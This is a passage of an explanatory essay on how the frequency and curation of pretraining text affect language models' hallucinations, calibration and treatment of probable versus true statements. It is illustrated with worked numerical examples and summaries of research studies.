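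Other recent studies found almost no relationship with frequency. *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (2026) asked models to match medical phrases to codes from a standard catalogue. How common a concept was explained only about 0.15% of the variance in how often the models invented a code for it (correlation −0.0386). *MemoReason* (2026) replaced the real names in 100 documents with fictitious ones and measured how much accuracy Olmo 3 lost on questions about the text. If frequency helped, documents with common names should have lost more accuracy, but the correlation between name frequency and accuracy loss was −0.103, with a confidence interval that included zero.

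### Why strong and weak correlations can both be right

Much of the disagreement comes from averaging. Suppose researchers sort questions into five equal groups by the frequency of the answer, and a model gets 40, 45, 50, 55 and 60% of them right. The correlation between group rank and accuracy is 1. But half of all the answers are right, so if each is scored 1 or 0, the variance of single answers is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The variance between the five group averages is 0.005. Frequency therefore explains only 2% of the variance in single answers (0.005/0.25), a correlation of about 0.14, even though the model is 50% more likely to be right on the most common group than on the rarest.

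*Learning Mechanism Underlying NLP Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning* (Tzach, Gross and colleagues, 2025) studied a small BERT model trained to fill in hidden words in Wikipedia text. The model's accuracy varied widely from one token to the next, but it rose with frequency when the researchers sorted the tokens by frequency and averaged neighbours into 200 groups. A developer can use such a result to predict how filtering the training data will affect thousands of facts, but it gives a user little help in judging one answer.

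Averaging only partly explains the weak results, because those studies also measured different things. The medical study counted concepts in 100,000 hospital discharge summaries, which may not resemble the models' training data. *MemoReason* put the relevant document in the prompt, so the model had less need for stored facts. Corpus counts are also incomplete. In *What Improves During Pretraining?*, Su, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that a search for exact wording misses passages that express the same fact differently. These counting errors make the measured relationship weaker than the real one.

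### A lower bound from facts seen once

A hallucination is a plausible but false statement by a model. Kalai and Vempala proved in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) that a calibrated base model will produce some hallucinations even if its corpus contains no errors. Their result concerns arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, that nobody can work out from other facts. For these, the rate of hallucination is close to the share of facts that appear exactly once in the corpus. Kalai and colleagues extended the proof in 2025 to cover prompts and the answer "I don't know".

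The reasoning begins with an estimate of how much the corpus leaves out. Suppose the corpus contains the birthdays of 1,000 people, 200 of them mentioned once and 800 mentioned five times each, for a total of 4,200 mentions. If we remove one mention at random, the probability that the remaining text no longer contains that birthday is 200/4,200, or 4.8%, because only the 200 birthdays mentioned once would disappear. The next mention from the same source should therefore concern a new person about 4.8% of the time. This is the Good–Turing estimate, which Alan Turing devised.

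A calibrated model writes about people outside its corpus roughly as often as other text of the same kind does. Since the corpus doesn't contain their birthdays, each of the 365 dates is equally likely to be right, and about 364 out of 365 answers will be wrong. If the model writes 10,000 birthday statements, about 476 will concern people missing from the corpus, and about 475 of those will be false. The model may still have memorised all 200 singletons, because their number is used only to estimate how many more people are missing.

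To prove this for any kind of model, Kalai and colleagues compare writing with the easier task of judging whether an answer is valid. The test consists of equal numbers of correct answers from the source and random wrong answers. The model counts as accepting an answer if it gives that answer a probability above 1/e, where e is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. They show that

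error rate ≥ 2m − v/e − δ,

where m is the share of test items that the model misjudges, v is the largest number of valid answers to a question and δ measures miscalibration. For birthdays, e is 364 and v is 2, since "I don't know" is also valid. The term δ is the difference between how often the model produces answers above the threshold and how often the source does. Pretraining tends to make δ small for the same reason that it tends to make base models calibrated.

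For a person outside the corpus, the model has no basis for accepting one date over another. Half of its judgements are wrong whether it accepts every date or rejects every date, and the same is true on average if it accepts some and rejects others. If a share u of the questions concerns such people, the share of misjudgements m is at least about u/2, so the error rate is at least about u. The Good–Turing estimate approximates u as the number of singletons divided by the total number of mentions.

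The full theorem subtracts some further terms. With N mentions and a singleton rate of sr, it gives

error rate ≥ sr − 2/e − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

with a probability of at least 99%. For the 4,200 mentions in the example, the third term alone is 1.31, so the bound is below zero and rules nothing out. In a corpus 100,000 times as large with the same proportions, that term falls to 0.0075. A perfectly calibrated model must then get at least 3.5% of birthdays wrong, and Kalai and colleagues prove that some calibrated model would get no more than 4.8% wrong.

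The singleton rate is the share of all mentions that are of facts appearing only once, which is 4.8% here. The share of different facts that appear once is 20%. In Kalai and colleagues' example, 20% of birthday facts appear once and base models should get at least 20% wrong, which fits the theorem if each mention counts separately. The rate therefore depends on how often people write about rare facts. In real text, many subjects are rare. *LMEnt* (2025) counts the hyperlinks for each subject in a Wikipedia corpus. Of the 4.3 million subjects with at least one, 993,000 (23%) have exactly one, while only 13,000 have more than 1,000.

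The bound does not make hallucination inevitable in every system. A model that answers from a fixed list and otherwise replies "I don't know" makes no errors, but it is badly calibrated as a model of its corpus, so δ is large. Kalai and colleagues therefore claim inevitability only for base models. The bound also does not predict how often a given model will hallucinate. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) tried to derive a precise formula from the 2023 version by treating it as an equality, but the weights on singletons and miscalibration varied considerably with the type of model, its size and the data.

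The 2023 version also depends on assumptions about facts that the corpus leaves out. *Innovation* (2026) explains that the basic form of this version gives no information once the corpus is large enough relative to the number of unseen statements. Kalai and Vempala avoid this by assuming that no unseen statement is far more likely than the rest. That assumption suits birthdays better than facts that follow a pattern. For example, a model can often guess an unknown person's native language from their country, so the bound would overstate the model's errors.

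### How curation changes the counts

Filtering or deduplication can reduce a common fact to a singleton or remove it. The table shows the effects of three changes, each made separately to the corpus of 1,000 birthdays. The first assumes that 300 of the birthdays with five mentions come from five copies of one page. The second drops half of the original pages at random, assuming one mention per page, and its result is an expected value.

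| Corpus | Birthdays left | Mentions | Seen once | Singleton rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1,000 | 4,200 | 200 | 4.8% |
| Copies removed | 1,000 | 3,000 | 500 | 16.7% |
| Half of pages dropped | 875 | 2,100 | 225 | 10.7% |
| Every page repeated twice | 1,000 | 8,400 | 0 | 0% |

Repeating facts adds no information about new people, so the last row cannot mean that the model will stop inventing birthdays. The theorem assumes that mentions are independent samples from a source, and copies are not. Copies in the original corpus also made 300 facts look better supported than they were, so removing them gives a more accurate estimate of how much is missing from the corpus.

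Deduplication also changes what the model learns. It deletes no birthday in this example, but the model now sees 300 of them once instead of five times and will probably recall them less well. The model also becomes more likely to write about rare people, because the copied pages take up less of the corpus. The bound then implies more errors in freely written text for a perfectly calibrated model. Real models may not follow this prediction. The benefits of deduplication that Ardalani and colleagues found don't show whether they do, because loss on held-out text doesn't measure how often a model is confidently wrong.

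Deduplication can change which answer a model gives the higher probability. Suppose one press release gives a company's founding year as 1998 and 50 websites copy it, while ten independent articles give 1996. In the raw crawl, 1998 has 50 of the 60 mentions, so a model that matches frequencies gives it a probability of 83%. If deduplication keeps one copy, 1998 has one mention in 11, or 9%. Both datasets contain the same information, but the model's confidence differs because the developer decided whether copies count as support. In FineWeb, many copies of a long-lived page can survive deduplication, so a claim gains probability when its page stays online longer.

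However, copies can be informative. Editors may reprint a fact because they have checked it or because many readers need it. Removing every duplicate would then make a widely used dosage no more prominent in the data than a stray forum remark.

*The Magic Correlations* (2026) suggests that strict educational filtering can preserve or raise accuracy while making calibration worse. The study compared models' confidence with their accuracy across types of task and data mixtures. The correlation was about 0.8 on science tasks but negative on commonsense tasks, where models were often confident in wrong answers. This pattern persisted after instruction tuning.

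### How a common fact displaces a rare one

The errors in the singleton bound concern facts the model has never seen. A model can also be confidently wrong about a fact it has seen, because it combines what it read about one subject with what it read about similar ones. A standard formula for smoothing counts gives a simplified picture of this, although a neural network does not compute it directly:

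P(a) = (nₐ + k bₐ) / (n + k).

Here n is the number of mentions of the subject, nₐ the number that support answer a, and bₐ the share of similar subjects for which a is correct. The constant k is the weight given to this general pattern, measured in mentions.

Suppose a person has a Polish surname, and the corpus mentions their country of birth twice, both times as Canada. Among people with similar surnames, 90% were born in Poland and 2% in Canada. If the model gives this surname pattern the same weight as 20 mentions (k = 20), it assigns Poland a probability of 18/22, or 82%, and Canada 2.4/22, or 11%. Canada becomes more likely than Poland at 18 mentions. At 30 mentions, Canada has 61% and Poland 36%. If a filter then removes two thirds of the pages about this person, leaving 10 mentions and all else equal, Canada falls to 35% and Poland rises to 60%.

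Such a model can be well calibrated overall. For people born in Poland with two mentions each, it assigns the right answer a probability of 91%. Across all people with such surnames, it is right 90% of the time with an average confidence of 90%, but it is wrong about every exception. Because calibration is an average over a set of questions, good calibration doesn't ensure accurate answers about people who differ from the majority of their group. If most members of a group are rare in the corpus, the model will also fill in more of the facts about them from other people.

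Many drug names have an ending that marks the drug's class, such as "-pril" or "-olol". *When a model reads a drug's class from its name* (Allen Institute for AI, 2026) reports tests of what Olmo 3 knows about individual drugs. The researchers found little sign of drug-specific knowledge for 51 to 59% of the drugs, and for another 12 to 18% the model appeared to rely on parts of the name. Relying on the name often gives the right class, and the answer can sound as well informed as one based on knowledge of the drug.

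Language models tend to confuse a word with others of the same kind. When Tzach and colleagues recorded which tokens their BERT model confused with each other, the twelve months formed one group, small numbers another, and names, mostly Russian, a third. The model had learned what kind of word belonged in the gap, but not always which one. Such errors read smoothly, so a reader can't spot them from the form of the sentence.

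Models have a different problem with more common subjects. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) separates false answers that are based on real associations with the subject from those that are not. It uses Wikipedia page views to estimate how common each subject was in training.

| | Least popular subjects | Most popular subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 5% | 52% |
| Wrong, based on a real association | 1% | 14% |
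| Wrong, without such a basis | 94% | 34% |

Popular subjects had far fewer errors, but a much larger share of those errors came from real associations (29% against 1%). A model might, for instance, name a country's most famous city as its capital. Inside the model, these errors resembled correct recall, so methods that look for signs of missing knowledge are likely to overlook them. Page views are an imperfect substitute for counts in a corpus, but the result suggests that a subject's popularity doesn't guarantee a correct answer.

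A common association can also outweigh evidence in the prompt. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) calls a wrong answer a shortcut when the corpus pairs it with the task more often than it pairs the correct answer with the task. Suppose the corpus contains the wrong pairing 9,000 times and the correct one 100 times, so the prior odds are 90 to 1 for the wrong answer. If the evidence in the prompt favours the correct answer by 20 to 1, a model that combined the two perfectly would still give the wrong answer a probability of 82%. Evidence of 100 to 1 would make the correct answer more likely.

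*When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) tested the effect of frequency by varying how often invented people appeared with a given institution in training. The study created 50 pairs of people, with biographies that included institutions, awards and societies, and continued training the same model on different schedules. Each test prompt contained both biographies from a pair. Both mentioned the institution, so only other facts in the prompt could identify the right person. The training schedule still affected which person the model preferred. Since each run began from the same saved model and the study swapped the roles within each pair, the exposure must have caused the difference. The result comes from continued training on invented people, so it does not show how strong the effect is after ordinary pretraining.

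The order of names in a sentence can change how sure a model is that the sentence is true. *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (2025) tested OLMo 2 models on facts written in both directions, with either name first, using counts from the open Dolma corpus. According to Ai2's summary, a model was more likely to accept a fact as true when the sentence began with the common name and ended with the rare one. The gap largely disappeared when both names were common. The two versions are logically equivalent, so the difference reflects how people usually write about the subject.

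### What a count leaves out

Mentions raise the model's confidence most when they agree. In the formula above, 30 mentions of Canada gave it a probability of 61%. If there were 100 mentions, split evenly between Canada and another country with the same small starting share, each country would have a probability of only 42%. Yet the second case would look better documented in a search that counts how often a name appears.

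Variety of wording also matters. *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (2026) used language models to rewrite source material as blog posts, textbooks and question-and-answer pairs, then continued training OLMo 2 on the results. A mixture of the three forms worked best on multiple-choice questions about facts, while textbooks alone worked best on questions that required inference. Across 11 rewriting models, OLMo 2's accuracy after training rose with the amount of text the rewriting model produced (a correlation of 0.68), but did not depend on that model's own knowledge of the subject. Volume and variety both appear to help, so deleting a near copy may hurt learning more if the copy words the fact in a new way.

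Some facts are harder to learn than others that appear equally often. *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* (2026) compared a small OLMo 2 model with a larger one, which stood in for the true distribution of text. Among contexts that were about equally common, the small model's predictions were worse where more continuations were plausible. A rare fact in a predictable sentence may therefore be easier to learn than a more common fact in a sentence with many plausible continuations.

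The type of fact also affects whether a model invents an answer or responds that it does not know. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) tested four models with questions about invented subjects, none of which appeared in the training data. The models made up answers more often for relations that a single simple transformation inside the model captures well, with correlations of 0.58 to 0.84 across 15 relations. This may be because such a transformation produces a plausible answer for any name, whether or not the name was in the training data. The finding is a correlation over a small set of relations, but it shows how confidence can differ between facts that appeared equally often in training.

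How much a model learns from each mention of a word depends on the rest of the corpus. *LongTail-Swap* (Algayres, Saint-James and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 16 small models preferred sentences that used a word correctly. Accuracy was about 21 percentage points lower for rare words than for frequent ones with a corpus of 10 million words, and about 16 points lower with 100 million. Words that had appeared equally often were, on average, learned better in the larger corpus, probably because the models understood more of the surrounding language. Filtering a corpus can therefore weaken a model's grasp of a rare word even if every sentence containing that word is kept.

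## Why is probable text not the same as true text?

Pretraining teaches a model how likely people are to write a sentence, but users usually want to know how likely the sentence is to be true. Text probability is the probability a model assigns to a string of words, while event probability is the chance that something happens or is true in the world. Wagner and Abend argue that the two are equal only if the corpus reports events faithfully and in proportion to how often they occur, which ordinary text does not do.

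### Imitating, answering and stating a probability

Wagner and Abend use a biased coin to explain the problem. Suppose the coin lands heads 60% of the time, but people who write about coin tosses write "heads" 70% of the time out of habit. A perfect model should treat this coin differently depending on its task.

| Task | Output of a perfect model |
|---|---|
| Imitate text about coin tosses | "Heads" 70% of the time |
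| Give the best single answer | "Heads" every time |
| State the probability of heads | "60%" |

Pretraining trains a model to imitate text. Post-training shifts it towards giving the best answer, because developers reward individual responses and a model gets the most reward by always producing the highest-rewarded one. Only the penalty for moving far from the pretrained model limits this shift.

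If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most accurate strategy is to always guess heads, which is right 60% of the time. Guessing heads 60% of the time and tails 40% is right only 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time. So a model trained for accuracy should put all its probability on "heads", and you then can't tell from that probability how biased the coin is.

A small change in the prompt can switch the task from imitating text to answering a question. After the words "The keys to the cabinet", a good imitator gives "are" roughly the probability it has in the corpus. If a user instead asks which word is most likely to come next, the best answer is "are" every time. Some studies call instruction-tuned models overconfident because their answers have higher probabilities than their accuracy justifies. Wagner and Abend use the distinction between the two tasks to argue that these probabilities were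 never supposed to match accuracy.

Even a language model that imitated its training text perfectly would learn the probabilities of events only if that text met unusual conditions. Writers who saw an outcome would have to report it accurately and never leave it out. Writers who made predictions would have to know the true odds and guess each outcome in proportion to them. Forecasters rarely guess this way, because they are right more often if they always predict the likelier outcome. If ten forecasters all believe there is a 60% chance of rain and all write "it will rain", the training text contains ten predictions of rain and none of dry weather.

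### What people leave unwritten

For outcomes that people have seen, a short formula describes the gap. Let p(y) be the share of cases in which y happens and r(y) the share of those cases that somebody writes down. Then

share of y in text = p(y) r(y) / Σ p(z) r(z),

where the sum runs over all outcomes z. This is the formula for selection weights again, with writers' habits in place of the developer's filters. Before any crawler fetches a page, people have already selected what to write about.

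Reporting bias is the gap between how often something happens and how often people write about it. In 2013, when researchers were building systems that collected general knowledge by counting statements in text, Gordon and Van Durme's *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* questioned the assumption that the two frequencies match. The standard example of this bias is that the phrase "people murder" is more common than "people breathe". *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026) explains that people write to communicate, and breathing is too obvious to be worth communicating.

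Text can make an unusual colour look more common than it is. Suppose 900 of 1,000 bananas are yellow and 100 are green, and people mention the colour of 2% of the yellow ones and 40% of the green ones. They then describe 18 bananas as yellow and 40 as green, so 69% of the bananas with a stated colour are green. A larger crawl would give the same percentage, because the extra pages come from people with the same habits. Anyone who knew the two reporting rates could divide by them to recover the true shares, but the rates can't be worked out from the text alone.

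In *The World of an Octopus* (2021), Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues compared the colours of 521 common objects as people perceive them, as text describes them and as language models predict them. The models' predictions correlated more strongly with the text than with human perception. This effect was weaker in models that had also trained on images. The text-only models were small. *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (2022) found that much larger ones, such as GPT-3 and PaLM, came closer to human judgements. A large model may be able to use indirect evidence, such as a recipe that tells the cook to wait until the bananas turn yellow.

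Scale has helped less with other kinds of unwritten information. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, studied models that learn from images and their captions. Someone who posts a photo is more likely to write "at the game today!" than to count the 37 people in it, and captions rarely mention what is absent from a picture. The philosopher Paul Grice described the conventions behind such choices. Speakers give as much information as the listener needs, but no more, and keep to what is relevant. "Six cats" takes more effort to write than "a group of cats" and rarely tells the reader anything useful.

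To measure how much such captions leave out, Kamath and colleagues searched them for keywords. They then read samples of 100 matches to estimate how many actually described a position, a number, an absence or an order of events. The table shows the estimated percentage of captions or other training texts that described each of these.

| Source of the text | Position | Number | Absence | Order in time |
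|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B, web images with their descriptions | 0.1 | 1.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| COCO, captions by annotators | 3.7 | 10.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Training mix of LLaVA-1.5, with captions by language models | 4.7 | 6.0 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| Training mix of Molmo, with detailed human captions | 2.2 | 16.8 | 3.2 | 0.3 |

For comparison, the word "black" alone appears in 3.2% of LAION captions. Open models scored on average 54 percentage points below people on tests of these four skills. Larger models and more data did not produce the skills by default. Adding translated captions from other languages did not produce them either, which suggests that speakers of many languages leave out the same things.

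Asking people for the missing information worked better. When annotators described the same COCO pictures using the more detailed instructions written for LLaVA or Molmo, their captions contained two to three times as much about numbers and positions. Kamath and colleagues then wrote instructions that also led annotators to mention absences and the order of events, and training on the resulting captions improved a model's reasoning. This remedy for reporting bias relied on commissioning text that people would not have written on their own, so filtering a crawl could not have supplied it.

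### One answer in several wordings

Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.25 to one wording of the true answer to a question, 0.20 to another wording of it, and 0.30 to the only common wording of a false answer. The false answer is the most likely string, although the true answer has a total probability of 0.45. A system that always outputs the most likely string will give the false answer every time. If the system samples according to these probabilities instead, it will give the true answer more often than the false one.

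Fifty copies of a sentence raise the probability of that exact string more than fifty paraphrases raise the probability of any one wording, because the paraphrases divide the probability among many strings. Longer strings also tend to be less probable, because a string's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities and each extra token can only lower it. In Krestnikov's experiments with mathematical problems, the wrong solutions that followed a consistent rule were on average about half a token shorter than the correct ones, which was enough to make the models appear to slightly prefer the wrong solutions.

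Grouping answers by meaning removes such splits, and it can also offset the effect of rewording a prompt. In a medical example from Dixon (2026), *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities*, a model assigns a probability of 0.45 to "urgent review" and 0.15 to "immediate escalation". After the prompt is reworded without changing the facts, the probabilities are 0.20 and 0.40. The most likely phrase has changed, but the total for urgent care is 0.60 both times.

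Grouping is harder outside such simple cases. Wagner and Abend ask where "probably heads" belongs, since it is neither simply "heads" nor a separate outcome. A long answer may also contain several claims, some true and some false, so it doesn't fit in any single group. And grouping only corrects for probability being split between different wordings. If the corpus mentions green bananas too often, adding the probability of "it is green" to that of "green" will not make the total more accurate.

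### Falsehoods that people repeat

People also write things that are false, and they often repeat each other's mistakes. Lecture slides by Rudinger (2017) report that KNEXT, a system that collected general knowledge from text, found 107 pieces of evidence that the Earth goes round the Sun and 50 that the Sun goes round the Earth. The right answer has the higher count, but converting the counts to probabilities gives it only 68%. Some of the 50 may come from histories of astronomy that describe the old theory without endorsing it, and a simple tally counts them along with sincere claims.

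Wagner and Abend make a similar point with a 2022 survey of American adults, in which about 80% said the Earth is round, 10% said it is flat, and 10% were unsure. A model that answered in these proportions would tell one user in ten that the Earth is flat, without indicating that most people disagree. A single answer describing the range of opinion would be more informative and could also include the evidence. A survey of beliefs is the wrong source for a question about the Earth's actual shape, because 10% of people believing it is flat does not mean there is a 10% chance that it is. Text also misrepresents what people believe, since those with dominant or unusual views tend to write more than others.

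Lin, Hilton and Evans introduced TruthfulQA, the benchmark of popular misconceptions, in 2021 to measure this problem. The best model they tested answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for people. Larger models generally did worse than smaller ones from the same family, which fits the idea that they had learned the misconceptions better. The benchmark is now mainly of historical interest, because a good score from a current model is weak evidence about what pretraining teaches. Its questions and answers have been public for five years, so newer models may have trained on them. Many of the right answers in the old multiple-choice version could also be found without the questions, using simple rules about the form of the answers, so its makers published a new version in 2025.

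### Impossible sentences and unlikely ones

Anyone who takes text probability as a measure of plausibility would expect a model to rate impossible events below merely unlikely ones. Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025), in *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, tested this on base models, including Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Mistral NeMo. They compared the probabilities of sentences that differed in one word, such as these endings of "The cure for the disease was discovered by the":

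- "doctor", which is typical;
- "guest", which is unusual but possible;
- "medication", which is impossible but related to the subject;
- "stamp", which is impossible and unrelated.

The models usually assigned a higher probability to the typical sentence than to an impossible one. But when the possible sentence was unusual and the impossible one contained a related word, every model performed at or below chance, in both English and Mandarin. For example, models tended to assign a higher probability to a car that "was given a parking ticket by the brake" than to one ticketed "by the explorer".

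Larger models were no better at this comparison. Michaelov and colleagues tested ten sizes of Pythia, a family of open models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, at 20 points in training. Performance on the other English comparisons generally improved with training, but on this one it never rose above chance, and the larger models tended to get slightly worse.

The training objective may be the reason. Words related to the subject are likely in almost any text, so predicting them lowers the loss. Sentences about explorers who write parking tickets hardly ever occur, so ranking them below an impossible sentence barely raises the loss. People also respond to related words. In an experiment that Michaelov and colleagues cite, people reading a story about an art museum anticipated "painting" more strongly than "toothbrush" after the words "after waiting in a long", though neither makes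 sense there. But people can then judge whether something is possible, a step that a sentence's probability doesn't include.

The study shows that sentence probabilities are a poor test of whether an event is possible. Its test sets were small, with 154 English and 57 Mandarin pairs per comparison, and all the impossible sentences gave an object a role that only a living thing can have. The frequency of individual words also affected the results. The study covers only base models and compares sentence probabilities, so it does not show that an assistant would answer wrongly if a user asked whether a brake can issue a parking ticket.

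### How to get an event probability from a model

Wagner and Abend conclude that a user who wants the probability of an event should ask the model to state it, unless someone has trained a separate estimator. When the task is to report the odds of an event with a 60% chance, the accurate answer is "60%", so aiming for accuracy no longer favours certainty. Developers can also improve stated probabilities through ordinary post-training, but they would have to change the corpus or the loss to remove a habit such as the preference for "heads" from the token probabilities.

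One objection is that current models often state probabilities badly. On the law school logic problems in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, the models' accuracy was far below their usual stated confidence. Wagner and Abend acknowledge this, but attribute it to today's models rather than the method. They suggest that a language model could reason its way to a formal statistical model and calculate the answer from it. Stating probabilities is also impractical for long outputs, since nobody can list every possible story with its probability.

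The older method also has a practical defense. In Nakkiran and colleagues' tests, base models were calibrated on short answers without stating any percentage. This result holds only for the questions tested, so it does not contradict the argument about coins and bananas, but it shows that sampled answers can be a useful guide to correctness, at least before post-training.

Dixon had a model sort 200 short market commentaries into four categories of investor mood, and compared the probabilities it gave to phrases for each category with the percentages it wrote when asked. The phrase probabilities matched the reference category 88.5% of the time, and the written percentages 81.5%. Asking for a number therefore lost some of the information in the model's distribution over phrases.

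Dixon's other experiment, which used simulated cases whose exact probabilities he knew, is closer to Wagner and Abend's position. The model's uncertainty over the raw phrases had almost no correlation with the real uncertainty (−0.001), but the correlation rose to 0.742 after he fitted a correction on 240 other cases. The fitted correction is arguably a separate estimator, which Wagner and Abend allow as an exception. Dixon, like Wagner and Abend, rejects reading raw token probabilities as event probabilities, but he differs from them over the best substitute. Fitting his correction requires reference probabilities, which are rare outside simulations, and putting the evidence earlier in the prompt could change the results. His study is a single-author preprint on two small, older models.

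Dai, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *ProbabilityBench*, measured how good current models' reported probabilities are. They built three simulated worlds with known exact answers: peer review, credit risk and an audit for leaked secrets. In the audit, a program names each report with 16 random letters, and half the time it replaces one of them with a secret letter. The auditor might know that the secret is one of eight letters and see one of those eight in the relevant position. A leak always puts one of the eight there, while a random letter is one of them with probability 8/26. The probability of a leak is therefore 1/(1 + 8/26), or 76.5%.

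Dai and colleagues gave sixteen models descriptions of such cases, along with 25 solved examples, and asked for a probability for each new case. They scored the answers by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for a perfect report. GPT-5.6 Terra did best on peer review and Claude Sonnet 5.5 on the other two worlds. Adding examples sometimes made the reports worse. With no examples, GPT-5.6 Luna's average divergence on peer review was 0.199, about what a model would get by reporting 21% for events with a true chance of 50%. With 50 examples, it rose to 0.411, equivalent to reporting 13%. Examples did improve Luna's reports on credit risk. Asking a current model for a probability thus gets at the right quantity, but the number still needs checking.

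### Why models are often right

Despite these problems, models answer many questions correctly, partly because on most questions the true answer appears more often than any single false one. A model that always gives the likeliest answer will then be right even if the true answer is only slightly more common. Suppose a corpus covers 100 questions. On 90 of them, 60% of the statements are right. On the other ten, 30% are right and the rest repeat one error. A model that sampled answers in these proportions would be right 57% of the time, while one that always gave the likeliest answer would be right 90% of the time but wrong on the same ten questions every time.

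A calculation also usually has one correct result but many possible wrong ones, so the wrong answers split their probability just as different wordings do. Krestnikov measured this effect in corpora that paired each correct solution with a wrong one, where a random error could take 12 forms on average. A model that only matches frequencies, and cannot predict which error will appear, gives the correct solution 50% and each error about 4%. It therefore ranks the correct solution first every time, even though it gives correct solutions no more total probability than wrong ones.

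To remove this advantage, Krestnikov added up the probabilities of all the possible errors and calculated

share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + Σ P(error)).

With random errors, this share was 59.0% for his 86-million-parameter model. When he counted only the error that appeared in the corpus, the share rose to 77.6%, and in direct comparisons the model preferred the correct solution 87.4% of the time. Most of the apparent preference for truth therefore came from the way errors divide their probability. The remaining preference, nine points above 50%, persisted when the corpus contained more errors. With four random errors for every correct solution, a model that matched those frequencies would give the correct one 20%, but his gave it 36.1%.

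The model had no such preference for correct answers when the false ones followed a consistent rule, and it favored the false rule once that rule was more common. When the false rule supplied 60% of the solutions, the model preferred its answer in 72% of comparisons, and at 80% it did so in 90%. Krestnikov found the same lack of preference in ordinary prose. He replaced names consistently in Wikipedia paragraphs, so that every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo". Models trained on equal amounts of original and altered text preferred the original in only 46 to 49% of new pairs.

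A further experiment suggests that errors affect a model more when it can predict them. Krestnikov made the false answer to each problem depend on one visible digit, a pattern that a model can learn. In models with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, the share of the correct answer fell to 43 to 45%, while with random errors it stayed at 54 to 57%. The models still gave the correct answer more probability than the particular false answer in the corpus. Krestnikov could not tell whether they had moved towards the false pattern or had just become less sure of the correct answer.

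He also withdrew three claims from the first version of his paper. The first was that models reject a false system more strongly the longer it takes to describe, because training rewards text that is easy to compress. His main evidence was that the correct solution won 47% of comparisons against one false rule and 79% when two false rules alternated at random. But the summed share hardly changed, from 47.9% to 47.8%, so the jump came from splitting the errors into two forms. He also no longer claims that models favour consistent errors over correct solutions, since differences in length explain that result, or that models of every size disfavour random errors.

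The surviving results come from small models and artificial errors, but they fit the other evidence. Typing mistakes and bad guesses differ from one writer to the next, so they rarely make any single false claim common enough to compete with the true one. Popular misconceptions and coordinated text, such as state-scripted news, repeat the same claim across many pages. Developers can't find these errors by checking whether many pages agree, because that agreement is what leads a model to treat the errors as probable.

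### Inferring what kind of source is speaking

A model can also do better than the overall frequencies by working out what kind of text it is reading. The same question gets different answers in a medical reference and on a forum for miracle cures, and the words before the answer usually show which one this is. In a simplified picture, the model's probability for an answer is

P(answer | context) = Σ P(source | context) × P(answer | source, context),

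where the sum runs over kinds of source.

Suppose 70% of the pages on a question in a training corpus are casual posts that are right 20% of the time, and 30% are reference works that are right 95% of the time. If the prompt gives no clue to the source, a model that matches these frequencies gives the true answer a probability of 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.95, or 42.5%. If the prompt is in a style 20 times as common in the reference works as in the posts, the odds in favour of a reference work rise from 3:7 to 60:7, and the same model gives the true answer a probability of about 87%.

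Joshi and colleagues proposed such an account in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2024). They suggest that truthful writers share features of style and subject, and that models learn to represent this group as a kind of persona. In their experiments, they could predict from a model's internal state whether its answer would be truthful before it began to answer. Training the model on true answers about some subjects also made it more truthful about others. The account predicts both findings, but neither proves it. The internal state might reflect how misleading the question is, for example, and the training might simply have made the model more cautious.

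If models weigh claims by style, a falsehood written in the right style has an advantage. *Formality is Favored* (2024), which Krestnikov cites, found that models trained on conflicting claims tended to follow the more formal and better-written text. This preference is sensible on most of the web, where well-written text has often been checked carefully too, but it fails for propaganda written as a news report. It also disadvantages people who write accurately in an informal style or a dialect, and quality classifiers have already removed more of their text.

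Developers could label training text with its source instead of leaving the model to infer it. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025), Gao and colleagues put each page's web address before its text for most of pretraining, then left the addresses out at the end so that the model would also work without them. A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained this way matched the results of ordinary pretraining with a third less data. Adding Wikipedia's address to a prompt reduced harmful output. Adding an invented address that sounded like a quiz site improved answers to general knowledge questions, which suggests that the model had learned to associate kinds of address with kinds of text.

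In *Implicit Meta-Learning May Lead Language Models to Trust More Reliable Sources* (2024), Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested whether a label can also change how much a model learns from a text. They fine-tuned models on definitions marked with random strings. One string marked definitions that helped answer questions, and another marked misleading ones. When the models later trained on new definitions, they made more use of those with the first string. Since the strings were random, the models must have learned from the data which one to rely on.

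Both methods keep text that a filter would delete and let the model treat it differently. But a page's address identifies where it appeared, not who wrote it or whether it is true. Address labels would miss most of the state-scripted Chinese text that Waight and colleagues traced, because other sites had copied it. Reliability labels would be more useful, but somebody would have to decide which sources deserve them, and that decision would be as open to error and bias as choosing the positive examples for a quality classifier.

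## How does what is common in the data become what the model treats as normal?

"Normal" can mean usual or proper. Broken sleep is normal for new parents only in the first sense. The pretraining loss depends only on what is usual in the text, but readers can easily take a model's output as a sign of what is proper, because a detail given without comment looks like the way things ordinarily are, and perhaps should be.

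Bear and Knobe (2017), in *Normality*, report four studies in which people's judgements of what is normal depended on both what they thought was common and what they thought was good. Their earlier conference paper, *Folk Judgments of Normality*, describes these judgements as a mixture of the average and the ideal. Someone who believes that people watch three hours of television a day and ought to watch one might therefore call two hours normal. Knobe (2022), in *The Average Isn’t Normal*, argues that people tend to use this value-laden notion, rather than the statistical average, to make sense of the world.

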